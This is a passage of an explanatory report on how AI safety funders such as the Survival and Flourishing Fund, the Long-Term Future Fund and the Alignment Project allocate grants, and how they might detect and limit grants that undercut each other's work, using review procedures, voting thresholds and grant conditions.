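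The S-Process accounts for one kind of interaction, when several donors give to the same applicant. In 2023 Tallinn was the largest donor to both SFF's round and Lightspeed Grants, a similar programme with similar applicants. Lightspeed Grants settled its amounts first, and SFF included them in its own calculation to avoid giving any applicant too much. A similar step for conflicts between grants would require someone to work out which applicants affect each other.

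### Can Recommenders correct for conflicts by hand?

Recommenders can lower an applicant's value if they think it would undercut another applicant. But one recommender's low value doesn't stop others from funding it. In the example, Ben would still fund the whistleblower programme if Ana set its value to zero. To prevent the grant, she would have to persuade him to lower his own value.

She can do so in the meetings if the others vote to discuss the subject. In 2021 the software suggested topics by highlighting disagreements. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it may miss grants that undercut each other. If Ana likes the laboratory, Ben likes the programme and nobody dislikes either, the software has no disagreement to highlight.

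Recommenders could also overcorrect. In the earlier pair, with v(A) = 10, v(B) = 8 and i = −12, a careful Recommender might subtract 12 from each project's value to account for the other. Both would then look harmful and get nothing, although funding A alone is worth 10. With i = −5, subtracting 5 from each would make the pair look worth 8 when it is worth 13. The right approach is to subtract the interaction effect once, from whichever project the donor would add second. But nobody knows which project that is until the algorithm has run, and it can change whenever a Recommender or the donor changes a function.

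The same difficulty arises when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reuses the functions for a different budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports SFF's simulations of what would happen if the donor had another $5m or $15m, so that other donors could see where more money might go. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests what AI systems can do, would receive $220,000 more in the smaller scenario and $1.21m more in the larger one. A charity that takes donations for a whistleblower project called OAISIS would receive nothing more with $5m and $300,000 more with $15m. If a Recommender had kept OAISIS's value high on the assumption that a conflicting project would go unfunded, the larger budget might fund both, making that assumption false. There is no sign that this happened.

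Time is probably the biggest obstacle. Mowshowitz says that Recommenders are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, although he has sometimes spent several times as long. In 2026 they had over 200 applications left after the preliminary round. At 30 hours, that is about nine minutes per application, including meetings. Two hundred applications also make 19,900 pairs, and checking each pair for five minutes would take one person about 41 working weeks.

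SFF could run a simpler check near the end of the round, when the simulation shows roughly who will receive money. It could ask each Recommender to name up to three pairs of likely grantees that might undercut each other. With twelve Recommenders, the donor would review at most 36 pairs, which would take about three hours at five minutes each. For any serious conflict, he could remove one applicant and rerun the simulation to see where that applicant's money would go. This requires no change to the algorithm, because he can already adjust the final amounts. The check would miss conflicts that no Recommender noticed, and the donor would have to judge which project to drop.

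A more ambitious change would be to add an interaction term to the software, which recommenders would fill in only for pairs they were worried about and leave at zero for the rest. The result could then depend on who goes first, unless SFF also changed how it takes turns. In the earlier example with i = −9, A was worth adding to B, but B was not worth adding to A, so an algorithm that hands out money step by step would fund both projects or only one depending on the order.

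### The Freedom and Fairness Tracks

In 2024 SFF added two specialised groups of Recommenders, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, alongside the Main Track. The Main Track has six Recommenders and each specialised track has three. Applicants can flag their application for either track, but every eligible application is open to all twelve Recommenders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* explains why SFF has separate tracks for the two values. SFF considers a society fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. It considers the two values compatible, but thinks today's politics associates one with the left and the other with the right. A group that needs broad agreement might therefore neglect both, even if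 everyone would benefit from them. Separate tracks give each value reviewers who are committed to it.

The Freedom Track is largely about concentrated authority. SFF calls AI a "force-multiplier" for people who want to control others, because it makes exercising authority much easier. For 2026, SFF asked applicants how to avoid concentrations of authority in governments, companies or elsewhere that could suppress free speech, hoard resources and perpetuate tyranny. This is close to what other funders would call anti-concentration work. The Fairness Track overlaps with it, since SFF asked that track's applicants about concentrations of wealth and power that benefit only a privileged few.

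Projects that serve freedom and fairness can undercut each other even if the two values are compatible. One of the Freedom Track's aims for 2026 is to keep self-governing territories free to try different ways of regulating technology. A Freedom Track Recommender might support a group that defends this freedom while a Recommender in another track supports a campaign for one strict set of rules worldwide, and both would be doing what SFF asked of them.

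The table shows how much money each group of Recommenders directed. The 2024 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Recommenders | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78m | $14.97m |
| Freedom Track | $3.29m | $13.99m |
| Fairness Track | $2.26m | $1.80m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69m | $3.58m |
| Total (allowing for rounding) | $19.01m | $34.33m |

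The Freedom Track's share rose from 17% to 41%. SFF had expected it to direct between $2m and $4m in 2025. SFF doesn't give a reason for the rise, but the donor's functions determine how much each Recommender directs, so Tallinn presumably found the Freedom Track's choices more worthwhile than he had expected.

SFF says that Recommenders "crossed track boundaries substantially" in 2025 and that this makes the distinctions between tracks less meaningful. Applications that targeted freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.82m from all Recommenders combined, so at least $2.17m of the Freedom Track's $13.99m must have gone to applications that didn't target freedom. Applications that targeted only fairness received $3.6m, twice what the Fairness Track directed in total, so at least half of that came from outside that track.

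### What a zero means

SFF lists how much each track gave to each organisation, and many organisations received a lot from one track and nothing from another.

| Organisation and year | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Objectives Institute, 2024 | $0 | $0 | $419,000 | $119,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation, 2025 | $0 | $0 | $195,000 | $0 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2025 | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
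| Palisade Research, 2024 | $586,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Palisade Research, 2025 | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
| The Future Society, 2024 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $97,000 |
| The Future Society, 2025 | $0 | $336,000 | $0 | $0 |

A zero means only that the algorithm never reached that applicant while spending that track's money. The zeros for the AI Objectives Institute in the Main and Freedom Tracks, and for MIRI in the Fairness Track, therefore don't show that the Recommenders opposed funding them. The clearest example is The Future Society, which in 2024 received nothing from any track but $97,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. An average above zero requires at least one value above zero, so at least one Recommender thought the organisation was worth funding but had better uses for the money.

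A track can also fund an applicant it gave nothing the year before. The Freedom Track gave Palisade Research nothing in 2024 and $441,000 in 2025, although at least two of the track's three Recommenders, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, were the same in both years. They may have changed their minds, but the track also had over four times as much money in 2025. Other applicants narrowly miss out. Manifund doesn't appear among the published recommendations for 2025, but according to SFF's simulation, it would have received $580,000 of an additional $5m.

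Sometimes another Recommender has already given an applicant as much as it can use, and sometimes nobody in a track has looked at the application closely. Conflicts of interest may matter as well. In 2021 SFF didn't let Recommenders fund organisations with which they had a conflict. If the same rule applied in 2025, it would help explain why MIRI received so little from the Main Track, because MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was one of that track's six Recommenders.

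A positive figure doesn't prove that the whole track supported a grant, since one enthusiastic Recommender can produce it while the others object. SFF lets Recommenders publicly disendorse a grant through a separate process. Even a clear objection would show only that Recommenders disagree about a grant, not that it undercuts another. Outsiders can learn little from the list about whether grants undercut each other, because SFF describes nearly all of them as general support.

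### The 2026 round

SFF planned to announce in September the results of its 2026 Main Round, which covers all three tracks. A search in early October found no list of grants or breakdown by track. Manifund's digest puts the round at $64m, more than twice SFF's highest estimate of $28m for the three tracks. The $29m from Dustin Moskovitz would account for much of the difference.

SFF is also running three smaller rounds in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own Recommenders and an expected $2m to $4m. It expects to announce the results by the end of November. These rounds run independently of the Main Round, so their Recommenders are even less likely to notice a conflict with a grant made there. Tallinn is the donor for all of these rounds, so he is well placed to compare the results. In describing the climate round, SFF mentions that AI may speed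 up the spread of clean energy but also increase demand for energy. Different groups of specialists could easily disagree about a mixed effect like this.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is a new funding platform that uses a version of the S-Process and opens it to any number of donors. Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure and helped to develop SFF's software, launched it in July 2026. Donors and evaluators (the equivalent of Recommenders) each submit the order in which they would like to spend money. Donors can rank projects, evaluators or both. If several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if donors with budgets of $10m and $5m both wanted a project to receive $90,000, they would pay $60,000 and $30,000.

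Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15m to $25m. This included $10m from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5m from Moskovitz. Manifund's digest gives a forecast of $45m, so more money may have come in since the launch. Applications closed on 23 August, and recommendations are due around 23 October 2026.

Habryka has dropped several of SFF's rules. Projects don't need a Speculation Grant, there are no special tracks, and evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, welcomes the changes because he can concentrate on areas he knows. They will probably help evaluators judge individual projects better. But a specialist in AI control who reads only control applications will not notice that one of them would weaken a whistleblower programme.

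Donors and evaluators on Lightcone Commons also cannot block someone else's grant. Habryka wants the platform to serve people who strongly disagree, and hopes they will criticise each other's plans while sharing the cost of projects they all like. By default, donors and evaluators can see each other's funding orders, and evaluators can comment on each other's written explanations. The platform has imported applications from the Long Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Participants could therefore spot conflicts between grants from different donors.

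Donors have their best opportunity to act on a conflict at the end of a round. Whenever one donor changes a budget or funding order, all the others can respond, and the round closes only when every donor has approved their own final grants. A donor who sees that another is about to fund project B can still withdraw from project A.

Donors who respond to each other's choices could keep changing their grants indefinitely. Suppose one donor wants to fund A unless B also gets money, and another wants to fund B only as a counterweight to A. If the first donor funds A, the second will fund B. The first will then withdraw from A, the second will withdraw from B, and the cycle can start again. Habryka says that if this happens he will arrange a compromise or remove a donor from the round, but he thinks it very unlikely. He is probably right for most grants, because donors seldom make one grant depend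 on another. Grants that undercut each other are the main exception, and a donor who took them seriously would have good reason to keep responding.

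## Does adversarial review catch grants that would harm other grantees' work?

Adversarial review means assigning someone to argue against a grant. If that critic knows what other grantees are planning, the review can catch a grant that would harm their work. But none of the objections SFF has published clearly concerns this kind of conflict. A funder can choose among four forms of review, and people could abuse any of them.

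| Form | What it could detect | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed critic | Side effects that the proposal leaves out | Staff could go through the motions and then claim to have tested the grant |
| Reviewer from a rival agenda | Clashes with plans that only people in the rival field know about | A rival could exaggerate the harm to block a competitor, or copy the applicant's ideas |
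| Veto | Serious harm that only one reviewer has noticed | One reviewer could block good work out of dislike or self-interest |
| Published dissent | Disputed grants that other funders should examine before adding money | Reviewers could damage an applicant's reputation without giving a reason |

### Appointed critics and rivals

Suppose a control laboratory asks for money to run staged tests on AI models. An appointed critic, perhaps a colleague of the investigator, could read the proposal and ask what else would change if the project succeeded. The critic might well notice that obedient systems could replace some employees. But unless the critic sees the funder's other grants, they won't know that the funder is paying for a whistleblower programme at the company where those employees work.

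A welfare researcher could tell the funder things that no proposal contains, for example that her group is about to ask companies to stop deceiving their models. She also has a reason to be unfair, because a bad review of the laboratory might leave more money for her field. The funder can limit this by asking her which of her results the laboratory's work would harm, and how. She could still exaggerate, but a funder can check a specific claim more easily than a low score. It can also check that she isn't just describing competition for money. The laboratory should then have a chance to reply, and the funder should make the decision itself.

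### Experiments on devil's advocates

In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy, in which someone has to argue against the group's preference. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers then looked at what further information the groups wanted to see. Groups tend to pick information that supports what they already think, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

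Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one who agreed with the assigned position, and one who disagreed with it. The real dissenter prompted people to think of more original solutions than any of the three, even the one who agreed with the assigned position. This is a slight problem for adversarial review, which assigns critics a position to argue. If the result holds for grants, a funder should ask a rival for an honest opinion, which might be favourable, instead of asking for the case against the grant.

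Devil's advocacy may still be better than no adversarial review. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that it generally produced better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that is closer to the problem of undercutting grants. 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, so the group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate before the discussion hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even if nobody had favoured the best candidate at the start. Conflicts between grants are often hidden in the same way, since one person knows what the laboratory will do and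 another knows what the whistleblower programme relies on. A rival reviewer could therefore be useful even if their overall verdict is wrong.

These results only partly apply to grantmaking. The job task had a correct answer, whereas a funder may never find out whether one grant damaged another. The participants also had little to gain by misleading each other, while a rival reviewer may have a salary at stake. And none of the experiments tested whether critics can spot harm to a third party, as a funder would need them to. The results support inviting people who really disagree, but they don't show how many harmful grants this would catch.

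### SFF's early veto

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) explains that any one of the six Recommenders could veto the group's official endorsement of a grant, but the donors, Jaan Tallinn and SFF itself, could still fund it. SFF would leave such a grant off the round's list of recommendations, although it promised to show any grant of its own on its homepage.

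The veto protected Recommenders from having their names attached to grants they opposed, but it did little for anyone whose work a grant might harm. The applicant could still receive the full amount, and outsiders reading the list would see neither the grant nor the objection. They also can't tell whether anyone ever used the veto.

The rule was still in force in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). It is missing from SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), and by the first half of 2022 SFF was using asterisks instead.

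### What the asterisks show

The table lists every grant that SFF marked with asterisks in its six general rounds from 2022 to 2025. SFF describes these grants as "controversial". One asterisk means that a Recommender wished to publicly disendorse the grant, or declare opposition to it, and two mean that at least two Recommenders did.

| Organisation | Year | Recommended | Asterisks | Awarded earlier as a Speculation Grant | What it does |
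|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Law Center | 2022 | $100,000 | 1 | None listed | Promotes legal rights for nature |
| Charter Cities Institute | 2024 | $119,000 | 2 | $20,000 | Promotes new cities with their own rules |
| Ovelle Bio | 2025 | $667,000 | 2 | $305,000 | Tries to make human eggs from stem cells |
| Zig Zag Technology | 2025 | $30,000 | 1 | $18,240 | SFF lists only "general support" |

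Disendorsement is rare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) contains none, and neither did either round of 2023. The four marked grants make up about 0.8% of the total for the six rounds, which is about $115m when the totals in the Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* are added to the figure for 2025.

None of the four cases is clearly about a conflict between safety agendas. Ovelle Bio works on fertility. The Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish* calls it a reproductive medicine startup, and Core Memory describes the company's goal as helping women make new eggs. Some people object to this technology on ethical grounds, and others may think a fund concerned with global catastrophe should spend its money elsewhere.

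The Charter Cities Institute is the most likely candidate. A city that sets its own rules might attract AI companies that want to avoid strict national laws, which would weaken a campaign for those laws. This is a guess, because SFF doesn't publish who objected or why, and people also oppose charter cities for other reasons, such as their effect on local democracy. SFF's list contains no evidence for or against a conflict involving Zig Zag Technology.

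Whether a grant gets an asterisk seems to depend partly on who reviews it. In the first half of 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $261,000 for the Charter Cities Institute with no asterisk, more than twice the disputed amount in 2024. Earth Law Center got an asterisk in that round but none with its smaller recommendation in the second half of 2023. Both organisations were also on the 2019 list, so none of that year's six Recommenders had vetoed them.

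The asterisks also come late. Speculators had already awarded Ovelle Bio $305,000, almost half of its total, and Zig Zag Technology about 60% of its total. The rest of the money could still go out, because one enthusiastic Recommender is enough to produce a grant. All of the Charter Cities Institute's money came from the Freedom Track. But Ovelle Bio had wider support, since $108,000 of its money came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender's averages.

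An asterisk may still influence other donors, but they would learn much more from a reason. SFF could ask each objector to choose between "poor use of money", "harmful to the public" and "harmful to another grantee", and to name the grantee in the last case. Recommenders can already publish their own evaluations if they respect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues, but some would probably hesitate to criticise a group they may have to work with. Three of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 chose anonymity, which makes it easier to be candid but harder for readers to tell whether an objector is a rival.

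### Scoring at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made mostly small grants from 2017 until its managers closed it in 2026. One manager investigated an application, and then colleagues scored it. Some of the managers planned to keep making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which has a similar procedure. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes that procedure in detail, though LTFF's rules may have differed.

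A principal investigator at the ARM Fund writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. The other managers are invited to read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold, which it says is likely to be between 2.5 and 3.

This gives a critic much more power than a Recommender has at SFF. Suppose five managers give a project +4 and a sixth, who mildly dislikes it, gives it −1. The average is 19/6, or about 3.2, so the project passes. If the sixth manager enters −5 instead, the average falls to 15/6 = 2.5 and the project fails. A manager who wanted to protect a rival project could therefore block this one by exaggerating. Using the median would prevent that, because it is +4 in both cases. But the median would also stay at +4 if a manager honestly gave −5 after noticing a serious conflict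 the others had missed. It might be better to pause whenever someone gives a score below −3 and ask that person to explain the harm before the others confirm their scores.

The ARM Fund considers some harms to other people's work. It tries to screen out projects with a high enough chance of serious damage, and it is especially worried about work that speeds up AI progress, which would leave everyone less time to reduce the risks. It also worries about "safety-washing", which makes dangerous AI look safe and could lead to complacency, and it wants to avoid funding people who might commit academic fraud or make honest inquiry harder. These are all harms to the field as a whole. The published criteria don't cover damage to a particular grantee's work, and a manager who knows of such a conflict may not read the application at all.

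Most of LTFF's managers spent the majority of their time doing the kind of work the fund supported, so they were fairly well placed to notice conflicts between grants, but also likely to know or work with applicants. In 2020 Oliver Habryka, then an LTFF manager, posted a draft policy under which managers would step back from some decisions about people or organisations close to them. This kind of recusal deals with personal and financial ties, so it wouldn't normally exclude a manager who just thinks the applicant's agenda is misguided. It could also keep out the person who knows most about a conflict between grants, such as a manager who works for the grantee that would be harmed. A fund could solve this by letting a recused manager submit a factual note without a score.

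Time would have limited any formal review. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that LTFF paid for 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, at an average of about $37,000. It accepted 50% of the applications that it didn't reject at first sight, which implies that about 650 received a fuller evaluation. A critic spending two hours on each would have needed about 33 weeks of full-time work, so it would have made sense to appoint one only for large or risky grants. Outsiders couldn't review every grant either, because 52 grantees, who received $1.41m in total, asked LTFF not to publish reports on their grants.

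### The unilateralist's curse

Even a thorough review at one funder may achieve nothing if the applicant can go to another. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this leads to too much harmful action even if everyone means well. Suppose several people share a goal and each can take some action alone. Each estimates how much good it would do, and some estimates are too high. If everyone relies on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. Adding people makes it more likely that someone will be optimistic enough to act.

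Suppose that funding project B would do more harm than good, perhaps because it would wreck a control project that another funder supports. Each funder that considers B has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If n funders judge independently, the chance that at least one of them pays is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each funder independently has a 10% chance of approving a harmful grant, the chance that at least one approves it is 41% with five funders and 75% with the thirteen in Manifund's digest. This can happen even if every funder is careful. The same problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, also applies to the Recommenders within SFF.

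Real funders aren't fully independent. In 2021 SFF recommended $1,417,000 of Tallinn's money for LTFF, and Habryka has been a reviewer for SFF and a manager at LTFF. If thirteen funders all relied on the same adviser, they would all make the same mistake, so the chance of one would stay at 10%. The actual risk for a project like B is probably between 10% and 75%.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should share information, be more suspicious of their own optimism, or defer to the group. A funder can start by finding out who else has considered a project and why they refused. Funders already pass applications to each other: the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) mentions two grants, worth $120,000 in total, that it referred to private funders. If a fund has found a possible conflict, it should include that in the referral, because a rejection for harm to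 another grantee should worry the next funder in a way that a rejection for lack of money should not.

### The cost of a veto

Giving every reviewer a veto would prevent most mistakes of this kind, but it would also let the most pessimistic reviewer block good projects. If each of six reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful, the chance of at least one veto is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With twelve reviewers, it is 72%.

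Unpopular projects would suffer most. The ARM Fund says its team, then working at LTFF, was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. Other funders were sceptical of communicating technical ideas to the public except through academic papers and dense blog posts. The videos have since reached hundreds of thousands of people, and the fund regards the grant as one of its better ones, though it is judging its own decision. If the sceptical funders had been able to block the grant, nobody would have found out whether they were right.

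Some useful rules require approval from more than one funder but not from all of them. Suppose five funders independently consider two projects. Each funder has a 10% chance of approving the first, which is harmful, and a 30% chance of approving the second, which is good but unpopular.

| Approvals needed | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
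| One of five | 41% | 83% |
| Two of five | 8% | 47% |
| Three of five | 1% | 16% |
| All five | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Requiring a second approval cuts the risk from the harmful project by four fifths, but it also cuts the good project's chance of funding by almost half. If the two kinds of project are equally common, a second approval is worth requiring when a harmful project does at least 1.1 times as much damage as a good one does good. A third is worth requiring only when that ratio is above about 4.2. The exact numbers depend on the assumed percentages, but the second approval provides most of the reduction in risk.

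A funder might therefore approve most grants with one supporter and require a second only if a critic describes a specific way the grant would damage someone else's work. The critic could be a rival, because the objection would only trigger another review. The second supporter should have read the objection and have no stake in either project. A rival could still delay an application by inventing objections, so the funder should set a short deadline and record which critics turn out to be right.

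## What can grant conditions do?

A grant condition is something a grantee agrees to do, or not to do, in return for the money. A funder could use one to reduce a conflict between two grants instead of rejecting one. A search found no published condition that an AI safety funder wrote for this purpose, but some existing ones could be adapted.

Take the earlier pair of projects, with v(A) = 10, v(B) = 8 and i = −12, which are worth only 6 together. Suppose a condition on A takes some effort to follow, which lowers v(A) to 9, but raises i to −5. The pair is then worth 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, more than the 10 from A alone.

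This only works if A's grantee complies. Let p be the chance that it does, and suppose the pair is still worth 6 if it doesn't. The expected value of the pair is

12p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 6p

which is above 10 only if p is more than two thirds. If the funder can't check whether the grantee is complying, it may do better to fund A and refuse B.

### Kinds of condition

| Condition | What the grantee agrees to | How the funder can enforce it |
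|---|---|---|
| Restricted purpose | Spend the money only on a stated project | Check the accounts and demand repayment |
| Reporting | Describe its progress at set times | Hold back later payments until the report arrives |
| Review before publication | Show results to the funder, or someone the funder chooses, before releasing them | Hold back the last payment, since nobody can undo a publication |
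| Matching requirement | Raise money from other donors first | Pay nothing until the donations arrive |
| Role in governance | Give the funder a seat on the board | Argue and vote at board meetings |

Reports from grantees can give a funder early warning of a conflict between grants, though they don't prevent it. For example, a laboratory working on AI control could agree to tell the funder whenever an AI company adopts one of its methods. The funder could then warn a whistleblower programme that employees there may soon see less of what is going on.

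Review before publication would let a welfare group or an auditor comment on a control method before companies start using it. The funder should again set a short deadline, in case the reviewer is a rival, and let the grantee publish even if the reviewer objects. A board seat gives the funder more influence than any of the other conditions, but directors generally owe loyalty to the organisation whose board they sit on, so a funder's representative can't simply use the seat to protect another grantee.

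### The sample award letter

*Grant Funding Award* is a sample letter from Survival and Flourishing .Com, PBC (SFC), a company that passes on grants from Jaan Tallinn. The letter has only five terms. The grantee may spend the money only on the purpose SFC fills in, unless SFC agrees otherwise in writing. It must send SFC whatever reports the letter lists, "if any". It must protect Tallinn and SFC from claims and costs arising from its operations, and it can't transfer the grant. California law applies.

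None of these terms concerns effects on other grantees. If a control laboratory's success ruined a whistleblower programme, the indemnity would protect Tallinn and SFC from any resulting claim but would not help the programme. The letter also gives SFC no right to audit the grantee and sets out no procedure for getting money back. SFC would have to sue for breach of contract or refuse to fund the grantee again. A lawsuit over a $30,000 grant could easily cost more than it recovered.

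Still, SFC could add a condition without redesigning the letter, because it has to fill in the purpose and the list of reports anyway. For example, it could ask a control laboratory for a yearly list of the companies using its methods.

### General support and freed-up money

Every purpose on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list begins with "general support". Some entries also name a project, such as the whistleblower project OAISIS, but only because a larger charity receives the money on the project's behalf. If SFC writes "general support" as the purpose in the letter, the ban on other uses rules out almost nothing.

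General support is useful because it lets a small organisation change its plans when a new AI system comes out, without asking the funder for permission. But it also lets the organisation start a campaign that undercuts another grantee, without breaking any term of its grant.

Restricting a grant's purpose may help less than a funder expects. Suppose an AI welfare group has $1m from other donors and plans to spend $400,000 on studying whether models have preferences and $600,000 on a campaign to stop companies from deceiving their models. A funder that also pays for control research likes the study but not the campaign, so it gives $300,000 for the study only. The group can spend the grant on the study and move $300,000 of its other money from the study to the campaign.

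| | Before the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Study | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Campaign | $600,000 | $900,000 |

A group can spend a restricted grant on a study, as the condition requires, and move the money it had planned to spend on the study to its campaign. The grant's only effect is then to make the campaign bigger. A restricted grant is certain to increase spending on its purpose only by the amount it exceeds what the grantee would have spent anyway. If the group would have spent $400,000 on the study, a $500,000 grant would add at least $100,000. Restrictions therefore work best for new projects, or for grantees with little other money.

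The funder could instead require the group to spend at least $700,000 on the study in total. This would close the gap, but the funder would need to see the group's whole budget, including other donors' money, and trust the group's account of what it had planned to spend.

### The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, which awards research grants, mostly of £50,000 to £1m. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total funding at £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. Applications are now closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) pays for some of the projects and has published its standard agreement for them.

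AI companies and philanthropists, including Tallinn, set up the smaller AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10m. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took over the fund when the organization that first managed it closed. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists 11 projects that shared more than $5m, including a system from Apollo Research for monitoring AI agents that may be scheming. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research on cybersecurity, required applicants to confirm that they could sign the fund's separate grant agreement.

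| | SFC's sample letter | Alignment Project (projects DSIT funds) | AI Safety Fund's 2024 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A blank for SFC to fill in | Only the agreed activities, which DSIT can change but the recipient can't | Technical research on the most advanced AI models, for up to a year and $600,000 |
| Reporting | A blank for reports, "if any" | Monthly | A timeline with milestones in the proposal |
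| Publication | No term | Any limits depend on the project and the funder | A plan for feedback from other researchers, and a procedure for sensitive findings |
| Use of results | No term | The recipient owns them, but DSIT gets a non-exclusive licence | An open licence, unless the applicant justifies limits |
| Other money for the same project | No term | The recipient must declare it, and DSIT can refuse to allow it | Not in the call |
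| Lobbying | No term | The grant can't pay for it | Not in the call |
| If the grantee breaks the terms | No stated remedy | DSIT can suspend payment, demand money back or end the grant | Not in the call |
| Effects on other grantees | No term | No term | Not mentioned, but proposals must address possible downstream effects of the findings |

A funder that wants enforceable conditions could learn a lot from DSIT's agreement. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, DSIT normally pays recipients monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, so it can stop paying as soon as something goes wrong. It can also audit a recipient for up to seven years after the agreement ends. If DSIT demands repayment, the recipient has 30 days to comply, but DSIT must first give the recipient a reasonable chance to fix any problem that can be fixed.

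The drawback is that a team with £50,000 has to keep much the same records as a team with £1m, and a project can't easily change direction. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says the terms are typically not negotiable. If DSIT included a badly designed condition about other grantees, applicants would probably have to accept it or seek funding elsewhere.

Two of DSIT's terms are fairly relevant to undercutting. One bars recipients from using the grant to help one part of government challenge another on topics unrelated to the grant's purpose. A private funder could write a similar term for its grantees, but that would be more controversial, because grantees are not departments of one organisation and may have good reasons to challenge each other. The other term, the licence, lets DSIT use a recipient's results to support other projects. This could make the interaction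 effect more positive, for instance if DSIT passed a control method to a team that audits models for secret loyalties.

The AI Safety Fund's rule on downstream effects also helps, because an applicant might mention harm to another group's work when responding to it. But the fund uses the rule to choose proposals, so it binds a grantee only if the grant agreement repeats it or includes the proposal. The fund also promised that criticism of its funders would not rule out a proposal, which matters when AI companies provide part of the money.

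Other members of the Alignment Project's coalition may use different terms from DSIT. For example, the standard agreement of ARIA (2024), a British research agency in the coalition, has a schedule of royalty percentages. Two grantees in the same programme could therefore have quite different obligations.

A search found no standard grant agreement from Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* has a copy of the funder's call for work on AI governance, which invited short expressions of interest in six subject areas and closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving has since moved staff time from that call to looking for important gaps itself. This may make conditions easier to use, because a funder that helps design a project can include a precaution from the start instead of adding it to a finished proposal.

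### SFF's matching pledges

In 2025 SFF attached a condition to about a quarter of the money it recommended. It gave 29 organisations matching pledges worth $8.83m, which Tallinn pays only if they raise money from other donors by a deadline. Each organisation chose its own deadline and rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. Another $0.88m that SFF had already awarded as Speculation Grants depended on matching.

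The rate strongly affects how much an organisation must raise from other donors to claim its full pledge. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3, so it needs $90,000 to claim $270,000. FAR AI, a research organisation, chose 0.25, so it needs $2.88m to claim $719,000. The 29 organisations would have to raise about $15.4m in total to claim all the pledges.

SFF wanted its pledges to bring more donors into the field, encourage those who already hoped to give more, and make grantees less dependent on the S-Process. It did not design them to deal with conflicts between grants, and they could make a conflict worse. If a control laboratory has a pledge and the whistleblower programme it undercuts does not, the pledge may attract outside money only to the laboratory.

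But the pledges show that SFF can make a grant conditional and that many applicants will agree. Pledges were optional, and applicants who accepted one got a boost from the algorithm, which counted the effect of the outside money they would need to raise. SFF could offer a similar trade to applicants whose work might undercut someone else's. Those who accepted a precaution would get a higher score to reflect the smaller conflict, and the rest could still apply on the usual terms. Somebody would have to estimate how much a precaution reduces a conflict, though, which is harder than counting donations.

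### The OpenAI board seat

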